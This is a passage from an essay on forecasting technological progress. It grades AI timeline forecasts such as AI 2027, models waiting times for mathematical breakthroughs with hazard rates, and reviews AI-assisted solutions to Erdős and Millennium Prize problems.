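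The largest miss was on annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. Part of the miss came from the starting figure, which was several months old. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to that, they would have forecast about $22 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the gap. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a single year.

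### Reality against *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project found that AI progress had been slower than its *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expected within a year would take about eighteen months.

That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. They first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters preferred the lower, category-based figure because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about AI's abilities.

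Individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. The time horizon for coding (the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that AI systems complete at a stated success rate) grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error.

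Another part of the delay came from misjudging the starting point. The forecasters had assumed that AI was already speeding up software research noticeably in early 2025. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that its estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

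In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. The group also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase may not be entirely due to faster progress.

A scenario's dates can differ from its authors' forecasts, so AI progress that is late against AI 2027 can still be on time, or even early, against what some of its authors believed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an AI system better and faster than the best human programmers, was 2030.

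Lifland's model gave December 2028, and he moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns. In the August update he wrote that he was glad he had done so. He also made his new forecast later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin, because the team had tested that model more thoroughly. The new model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030, which his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered to 60%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

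Both men moved their forecasts only to later dates, which Kokotajlo called a huge mistake in 2023. Lifland has a better reason than most, because he was allowing for mistakes in his own model, and the error in the graph had made progress look too fast. But nobody has yet built a superhuman coder, so when Lifland says that 2030 looks more accurate than 2028, he can only be comparing an old forecast with a newer one.

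### The 2023 dialogue, nearly three years later

Erdil had the longest timeline in the dialogue that Habryka organised. In his median scenario, AI systems might win olympiad gold in about five years, and individual laboratories might earn about $30 billion a year in ten years. AI systems won olympiad gold in 20 months, about a third of the time he allowed. In August 2026 Reuters reported, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than twice his figure. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is higher than what it earned over the past year, but Erdil's scenario didn't reach $30 billion until 2033.

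In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil agreed that he had been too conservative on both. Even then, he didn't expect laboratories to earn between $30 billion and $100 billion a year until 2028 or 2029. He later explained that his forecasts had consistently been too pessimistic because he was hedging against a possible bottleneck in scaling. He was allowing for an obstacle that hadn't appeared by the date of the forecast.

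He hasn't shortened his main forecast by nearly as much. In a comment on the dialogue published by Habryka, he moved the automation of remote work from 40 years away to 30, a step towards his later estimate of 2045. He thought AI systems' ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act on their own was improving at roughly the rate he had expected. If those abilities determine when remote work is automated, early success at mathematics gives little reason to change the forecast. He also thought the world had turned out like the 75th to 80th percentile of what he expected in 2023. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be surprised at least that much in the same direction about once in every four or five forecasts.

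Cotra reviewed her expectations about a year after the dialogue. She had funded new benchmarks of tasks that take an expert between fifteen minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI systems to master them in two to three years. The systems seemed on course to do it in half that time. But she had also expected a product that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, and there wasn't one.

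Her revised forecast then turned out to be too fast. She thought benchmarks like Cybench and SWE-bench Verified might be nearly solved by early 2025, but at the end of that year the best scores on both were still around 80%. Her original estimate now looks more accurate than it did when she abandoned it.

She made the same kind of correction to the forecasts she registered in December 2024. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated 2025 results on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She pointed out that this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical value.

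In the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. It was a thought experiment, set about a year earlier than his median forecast. Looking back this year, he judged that the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months later than in the scenario. In that stage, millions of people treat an AI system as a co-worker. Others thought this was true of programmers but not of most people. They also disagreed about whether the scenario was precise enough to score.

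One participant in that discussion suggested multiplying all Kokotajlo's waiting times by 1.7. On that person's reading, the second stage had arrived in the second quarter of 2025 and the third in the fourth quarter, both about nine months late. Adding nine months therefore fits these two stages as well as multiplying does, so we still can't settle the old argument between the two rules. They give different dates for the fourth stage, with adding placing it in the second quarter of 2026 and multiplying in the fourth. Kokotajlo judged that this stage had already mostly arrived, which favours adding, but he was judging his own scenario.

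In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted some events too late. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which didn't appear.

### What makes a forecast too early or too late?

The forecaster's prior view explains some of these errors. People who expected a lot from AI in 2025 were often disappointed. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and another forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. The reviewer judged the first mostly false and the second false.

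AI revenue has surprised forecasters in both directions. At the end of 2025 it was almost double what the survey's respondents had expected, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the figure in *AI 2027*. But the scorecard *Situational Awareness*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that name, found that revenue in spring 2026 was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.

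Prior views explain less among people with less extreme expectations. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Erdil and Lifland disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive, but much of their disagreement is about how much can be inferred from benchmarks, so they could still agree on next year's scores.

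Cotra and Kokotajlo each underestimated progress on some things, raised their expectations, and then overestimated progress on others. Forecasters who correct their last error often overshoot in this way, especially when progress comes in jumps. This would produce errors in both directions even if the true balance of obstacles and shortcuts stayed the same.

A well-known forecast that Cotra made in 2020, with the kind of compute-based model she later used in the dialogue, shows how one number can determine whether a forecast is too early or too late. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much developers would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%.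 Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

Her figure came mainly from progress on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements there, while newer tasks had more left to find. So the size of this surprise depended on which test she used to measure past progress.

The choice of benchmark also affects forecasts. Suppose a test contains a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If an AI system's ability rises steadily, its score will rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The system will reach middling scores earlier than expected by forecasters who extend a straight line from the slow start, and top scores later than expected by those who extend one from the steep middle.

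The results for 2025 roughly fit this pattern. Forecasters expected too little progress on Cybench and OSWorld, where scores started at 35% and 24.5%, and too much on SWE-bench Verified, where they started at 71.7%. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks when the old ones are nearly solved or when models do badly on their harder successors, so many forecasting contests will begin when progress is slow, and AI will then surprise forecasters by being early. But this can't explain most of the MATH result, because the score rose from 7% to 50% through new methods, not because steady progress had reached the easy part of the test.

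It is harder to say whether practical use lags behind test scores, because practical use includes several things. Revenue arrived earlier than most of these forecasters expected. Everyday assistants came later than Cotra expected, and the speed-up of software research came later than *AI 2027* predicted. Revenue can grow quickly if a few groups, such as programmers, find AI very useful while most people find it only slightly useful. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies reserve for customers.

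For December 2026, Cotra forecast $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026) and the Reuters report already put OpenAI and Anthropic above $105 billion combined, although revenue reports that rely on unnamed sources may be wrong. For the same month, she forecast a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a best score of 167 by September, close to what her forecast implied for that point in the year.

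## How long do problems that wait for an idea take?

Forecasters can extrapolate from past scores on Epoch AI's index, but they have no comparable measure of progress toward proving a conjecture. Mathematicians may collect partial results for decades without knowing how much work remains. When progress depends on insight, a forecaster can start from the hazard rate, the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open, but nobody knows what that rate is.

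### If the rate were known

Suppose the blood-test company can't begin until somebody works out what kind of molecule to look for. In the simplest model, the hazard rate, h, is known and constant. The probability that the problem is still open after t years is then an exponential curve, S(t) = e^(−ht). If the median wait is eight years, h is about 0.087 a year and the 90th percentile is about 27 years.

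In this model, past failure doesn't change the forecast. If nobody has had the idea after ten years, the median further wait is still eight years, just as a run of tails doesn't affect the odds on the next toss of a fair coin.

### If nobody knows the rate

Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nobody can tell which. An easy problem has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and a hard one 0.01, so they take an average of five and 100 years respectively. At the start, the average wait is 52.5 years. Easy problems rarely stay open for ten years, so if this one does, the chance that it is hard rises from 50% to 87%, and the average further wait rises to about 88 years. The expected wait grows because researchers have learned from ten years of failure that the problem was probably hard all along.

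A real problem could have any positive rate h, so the forecaster has to spread probability over all of them. A convenient way to do this is the gamma distribution, f(h) = bᵃ hᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bh) / Γ(a), where Γ(a) depends only on a. The average rate is a/b, with b measured in years, and a larger a means the forecaster is surer of the rate.

The survival function is the average of e^(−ht) over all the possible rates, weighted by f(h). Multiplying e^(−ht) by e^(−bh) gives e^(−(b + t)h), and the area under the curve hᵃ⁻¹ e^(−ch) is Γ(a)/cᵃ for any positive c. With c = b + t, the average is therefore

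S(t) = bᵃ / (b + t)ᵃ = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

With a = 1 and b = 8 years, this is 1/(1 + t/8), the heavy-tailed curve used earlier for a single route.

| Time since the forecast | Still open, known rate | Still open, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 84% | 80% |
| 8 years | 50% | 50% |
| 27 years | 10% | 23% |
| 72 years | 0.2% | 10% |

Not knowing the rate makes very long waits much more likely, but it also raises the chance of a solution within two years from 16% to 20%. Kokotajlo's advice to widen a forecast in both directions therefore applies here, although most of the widening is toward later dates.

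The less sure the forecaster is of the rate, the heavier the tail. With the median kept at eight years, raising a from 1 to 2 lowers the 90th percentile from 72 years to about 42, and lowering a to 1/2 raises it to 264. The long waits come from rates close to zero. With a = 1 and b = 8, there is about an 8% chance that the rate is below 1% a year. If the forecaster could rule out such low rates, the tail would no longer be heavy.

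Under the same formula, each year of failure lengthens the forecast. If the problem is still open after s years, the probability that it stays open for another t years is S(s + t)/S(s), which simplifies to (1 + t/(b + s))^(−a). This is the original curve with b + s in place of b. With a = 1, each year without a solution adds a year to the median further wait, which is eight years at the start, 18 years after ten years of failure and 48 years after forty.

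The average wait is no use when a = 1. The forecaster gives rates near zero enough probability that their very long waits make the average infinite.

### Several routes with the same unknown rate

In the earlier example, each of the four routes had its own unknown rate. Suppose instead that four laboratories are looking for the molecule in different ways, and the strength of the disease's trace in the blood sets the rate for all of them. If the trace is faint, all four rates are low.

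For a given rate h, the chance that all four laboratories are still looking after t years is e^(−4ht). Averaging over the unknown rate as before gives S(t) = 1/(1 + 4t/8), or 1/(1 + t/2). The median wait is two years and the 90th percentile is 18 years.

| Routes | Median | 90th percentile | Still open after 72 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 years | 72 years | 10% |
| Four, sharing one unknown rate | 2 years | 18 years | 2.7% |
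| Four, each with its own unknown rate | 1.5 years | 6.2 years | 0.01% |

If four routes share the same rate, every waiting time is a quarter of what it would be with one route, but the tail is just as heavy. The 90th percentile is still nine times the median, and far out in the tail, doubling the time only halves the chance that the problem is still open. If each route has its own rate, doubling the time there divides that chance by about sixteen.

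When several routes share the same rate of success, failure on one also lengthens the expected wait on the others. If one laboratory has searched for ten years without success, a second laboratory starting today with its own method should expect a median wait of 18 years instead of eight.

Putting four times as many people or computers on a single route has the same effect as adding three routes with the same rate, as long as the extra effort doesn't duplicate existing work. Forecasters who know that effort will quadruple can move all their dates earlier, but their uncertainty remains just as large relative to the expected wait.

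### The record of mathematical conjectures

Mathematics is a good place to test this model because a conjecture usually has a clear starting date and a clear solution. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found usable dates for 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list. By January 2012, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of them, and 84 were still open.

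An earlier analysis in New Scientist had used only 18 solved problems, which leaves out the slowest ones. Hisano and Sornette avoided that error by including open conjectures. They generated artificial histories of conjectures from four curves and compared them with the real list. An exponential with a rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted about as well as anything else. They couldn't reject it, and preferred it because it was the simplest.

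The other curves they fitted have very different tails. The table gives the waits implied by their figures for three of the four.

| Curve | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 230 years |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 310 years |
| Burr type III | 15 years | 780 years |

The lognormal and Burr curves both have heavy tails. The exponential type fitted slightly better, but not significantly. The Burr median is so short because Hisano and Sornette dropped all waits under 20 years before fitting, so the data did little to constrain the number of short waits.

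They dropped those waits because they suspected the list was missing many of them. A conjecture proved within three years seldom becomes famous enough for Wikipedia. If there had been one forgotten conjecture, solved within five years, for every conjecture on the list, the true median would be about five years instead of 69. The 1% rate therefore applies to problems already well known for resisting attempts to solve them.

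The growth of mathematics hides the other end of the curve. The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population. At that rate, 100 new conjectures this year would correspond to about 14 in a year a century ago and two in a year two centuries ago. Hardly any conjectures are old enough to have taken 200 years to solve, so the list would contain few such cases even if the true tail were heavy.

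More mathematicians also means more attempts on each open problem. If their number grows 2% a year, a century-old conjecture has about seven times as many people available to work on it as when it was new. In the unknown-rate model, the problems that survive longest are the hard ones, so the share solved each year should fall as conjectures age. The growing number of mathematicians raises that share, and the two effects could cancel, leaving a distribution of solution times close to an exponential.

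Bergal reports a similar exercise in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the chance that a conjecture stays open to any given age. For each interval of age, this method takes the share of conjectures open at the start that were still open at the end, then multiplies the shares up to the given age. Conjectures that are still open count up to their present age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely.

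That is a rate of about 0.6% a year, well below Hisano and Sornette's 1%, although both groups started from Wikipedia. Bergal warns that fame could distort the result. For example, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and to call a conjecture notable if it was hard.

So the best data on conjectures neither prove nor rule out that waits for an idea have a heavy tail. The case for a heavy tail still rests on the argument that a forecaster who doesn't know the rate should allow for very low rates.

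### Forecasting P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. The New Scientist analysis put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%, and Hisano and Sornette put it at 41%. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

One failure doesn't discredit a forecast of 41%, but the figure looks too high for their own model. They say they combined the 1% rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation. A constant 1% rate over the 53 years from 1971 gives the same 41%. But by 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, leaving only 12 in which one could still be found. A 1% rate over 12 years gives about 11%, or 13% if the rate grows by 2% a year from 2012. Bergal's half-life gives about 7%.

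The computer scientist William Gasarch asked theorists when they expected the P versus NP problem to be solved. In *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), 62 of his 100 respondents expected a solution before 2100. When he repeated the poll in 2012, 53% did. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year would give a 62% chance of one before 2100 starting from 2002, and 59% starting from 2012, so the theorists' answers roughly agree with the conjecture data. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the polls counted someone barely convinced that a solution would come by 2100 the same as someone who was certain.

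Over the same decade, the share of respondents who believed P and NP are different rose from 61% to 83%, then to 88% in 2019. Theorists became more confident of the answer but did not expect a proof any sooner.

### Can computing power raise the rate?

All these forecasts assume that mathematicians will keep working roughly as they have. A problem's hazard rate is the number of serious attempts each year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If computers can make many more serious attempts, the rate could rise sharply, even for a problem that seemed to need a new idea.

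A problem's age is also a poor guide to its difficulty if few people have worked on it. As far as anyone can tell, a problem posed in 1981 that nobody has tried is no harder than one posed last week. In the model, only years in which people seriously worked on the problem should therefore lengthen the forecast.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them in obscure papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved" on the site between January 2024 and August 2025.

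In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem that looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT found an existing solution. He and a colleague then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Those searches didn't shorten the wait for an idea, because the solutions they found already existed.

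New solutions were rarer at first. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using the company's Gemini model on 700 problems marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine others. That month, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem for which nobody could find an earlier proof. They had learned that the model got further when their prompt made a problem sound easier than it was. Hirschman thought people, too, achieve more when they underestimate the difficulty.

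In May another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four.

Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems solved with AI were obscure, forgotten until his website listed them, and solvable with straightforward changes to known techniques. They had stayed open so long mainly because they were neglected, and AI made attempts that nobody had bothered to make.

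An open problem can have a very small audience. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought he knew ten people who would appreciate a solution to a 1983 problem about an optimisation method. He had tried it a few times before he worked on it with ChatGPT, which kept giving him wrong proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He saved the correct parts and fed them back. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work spread over three days, and the full result a few days later.

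### Problems that experts had long attacked

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a result that neglect can't explain. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. Most mathematicians believed the limit he conjectured. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

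Bloom lists this problem among three famous ones that AI solved after mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them. AI found the idea that the unit distance problem had lacked for 80 years, and mathematicians then used it on other problems. Within days, a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove one version of another well-known Erdős conjecture.

Examples like these don't show the success rate, because laboratories and hobbyists have usually announced their successes and said little about their failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that when OpenAI presented ten more results in August, it didn't disclose how many problems its model had failed to solve.

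Epoch AI and Bloom therefore set up a trial that would count every failure. From the 652 open problems on his site, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he found most interesting and apparently difficult, requiring that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

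Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. The test required proofs in Lean, which made it harder than the mathematics alone. The written proof for the unit distance problem took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures, including one Erdős posed in 1931.

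| Conjecture (number on Bloom's site) | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | still open | 0 of 172 |

These attempts are better evidence that rates vary widely than the lists of famous conjectures are. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If every conjecture had the same 7% chance of being solved on each attempt, six successes in six attempts would happen less than once in a million times. The model could solve some of the conjectures easily but gave no sign that it could solve most of them, although Bloom had judged them all difficult.

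Spending more helped, but with diminishing returns. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000 on average. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, although that includes solving some of them repeatedly.

Other people's results soon overtook Epoch AI's. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of results. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from that release. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year, 68 conjectures would have about 0.17 solutions after three months, a hundredth of the actual number.

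Bloom fixed the list in advance, so it is close to the fair sample described earlier, though it lacks dated forecasts and covers only a few areas of mathematics. The hundredfold figure probably overstates the lasting change, because a much stronger model will solve the problems within its reach soon after it arrives, leaving harder ones.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%, which is an upper estimate until mathematicians have read the papers. Within a day, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn three manuscripts for errors and revised 14 others.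 Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

Under the unknown-rate model, a faster rate could greatly shorten the wait for a solution to an old problem. If mathematicians have worked steadily on a problem for 80 years, starting from a = 1 and b = 8, the median further wait is 88 years. If AI multiplies the rate by a hundred, the median falls to about 11 months. A forecaster who looks only at the 80 years of failure will miss this. But the calculation assumes that AI raises the rate of every problem by the same factor, which is unlikely. The mathematician Trefor Bazett says in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) that AI does far better in some fields, such as graph theory, than in others.

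### The laboratories' larger claims

That August article said the Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The article's assessment held for about a month. The table shows the main claims since then and how far outsiders had checked them by late November 2026.

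| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when a force acts on the fluid | 8 September | Lean proof published; mathematicians think it correct, but it doesn't match the written paper |
| OpenAI: the Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Proofs published; experts were still working through them in early November |
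| OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically | 26 October | A committee that OpenAI convened accepted it on 10 November; written proof unpublished |
| Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude: the Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Lean specialists certified it the next day |
| Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster: the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | 20 November | No outside check reported; part of the evidence unreleased |

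The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean's mathematics library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. They compared that statement with the library's own version using two independent tools, and several separate programs checked the proof. For the Riemann proof, this certification contradicts Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, which said some days later that no outsider had confirmed the statement.

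The Clay institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result contain different arguments. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

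If the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs are both correct, two of the six open Millennium problems were solved within three months. If each problem had a 1% chance of being solved per year, the chance of at least two being solved in the same year would be about 1 in 700. The two results share a cause, so they are closer to one surprise about AI than to two separate surprises. Even so, it is hard to believe that the old 1% rate still applied.

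In The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." But the mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next one solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year.

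OpenAI ran up to 10,000 copies of its model for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. If an hour of one copy's work counted as an hour of a mathematician's, that would be up to 440 working years. The comparison is crude, but it shows how a laboratory can fit decades of attempts into a few days.

Some problems that seem to need an idea may mostly need labour. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says Balaban's programme had no obvious flaw but was very complicated. He thinks mathematicians would have finished it by the 1990s "if there had been ten Balabans." Adamczewski and Bloom similarly suggest that a small, overlooked change in existing methods may settle some famous conjectures. Nobody can tell beforehand which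 problems are like this, so forecasters can't safely set a low rate just because a problem is old and famous.

The Riemann proof involved a person's judgement as well as computing power. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't yet understand.

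A proof can now arrive before an explanation. Until recently, a mathematician could hardly prove a conjecture without also understanding why it was true. But James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Riemann hypothesis now has a correct proof too, but mathematicians can't yet explain it, so whether the wait is over depends on which of the two a forecaster asked about.

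Not every problem is being solved faster. OpenAI's September attempt included P versus NP, but the company announced no solution. Its later claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't settle whether P equals NP. If the hypothesis were true, P and NP would have to be different, but if it is false, they could still be equal or different.

The new proof doesn't address the second half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, which is whether the theory rules out particles without mass. Witten sees no earlier work like Balaban's to build on for that half. He guessed, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish," that a solution is "pretty far off".

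## Are arrivals driven by scale easier to date?

Witten could only guess at the date of a proof. When scale drives progress, a forecaster can extrapolate the growth of the input, which usually narrows the range of plausible dates. But the forecaster also needs to estimate how much input the goal requires, and some well-known forecasts failed because that estimate was wrong.

### The threshold model

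Suppose the blood-test company knows what kind of molecule to look for and will find it once it can screen 100 million times as many molecules as it can now. That is an increase of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If its screening capacity grows exactly tenfold every year, it will find the molecule in eight years.

Real growth is uneven. In the threshold model, the logarithm of the input rises by g orders of magnitude in an average year, with random yearly shocks of standard deviation σ, and the goal arrives when the total rise first reaches D. The mean wait is D/g. Independent shocks add up, so over that time they build up a variance of Dσ²/g, measured in orders of magnitude. The company needs 1/g years to make up a shortfall of one order of magnitude, so we divide by g² to get the variance in years:

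mean = D/g, variance = Dσ²/g³.

With D = 8, g = 1 and σ = 0.5, capacity grows between threefold and thirtyfold in a typical year. The mean wait is eight years, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 years and a 90th percentile of about 9.9 years.

The range is this narrow only because the company knows its threshold. If it had only an estimate, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, that would add a standard deviation of three years to the arrival date, about twice as much as the uneven growth adds. The variances sum to 11, so the combined standard deviation is about 3.3 years. The 90th percentile rises to about 12.3 years, and the 10th percentile falls from 6.3 years to 3.8, because the threshold is as likely to be lower than the estimate as higher.

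The table compares these waits with the two kinds of wait for an idea. In the last row, there is a 50% chance that screening will work, at an uncertain threshold, and a 50% chance that the company will have to wait for an idea, which arrives at an unknown rate.

| What the company is waiting for | Median | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, known threshold | 7.9 years | 9.9 years | 1.3 |
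| Scale, uncertain threshold | 7.9 years | 12.3 years | 1.6 |
| An idea, known rate | 8 years | 27 years | 3.3 |
| An idea, unknown rate | 8 years | 72 years | 9 |
| Even odds of scale or an idea | 7.9 years | 32 years | 4 |

The last row resembles Erdil's position in 2023, when he gave the compute-based models even odds of capturing most of what matters. In this example, doubt about whether scale is enough hardly moves the median but more than doubles the 90th percentile. So even a forecaster who measures the input perfectly can have good reason to allow for a very long wait.

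The wait also depends on the growth rate, g. If g halves, the mean wait doubles and the variance grows eightfold. Effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) has recently grown about tenfold a year for the leading AI systems. In 2020, Cotra forecast growth of only 3.6-fold a year because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Growing by eight orders of magnitude takes less than eight years at the recent rate and more than fourteen at the rate she forecast.

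### Chess

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had no measured trend to extend when they made their chess forecast. According to *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they relied on recent achievements, such as a computer that played a fair game of checkers and another that composed music, and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The computer champion arrived thirty years late, but in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again.

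In the 1970s, programmers found that a chess program's rating rose by about 200 points for each extra half-move it looked ahead. Each extra half-move required the program to examine about six times as many positions. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) projected this trend forward. They had built Deep Thought, which played at grandmaster strength and examined 750,000 positions a second, and some of them were now designing a successor at IBM that would be at least a thousand times as fast. If the trend held, the successor would be rated about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 points above world champion Garry Kasparov's highest rating. They expected that, with other improvements, it would beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

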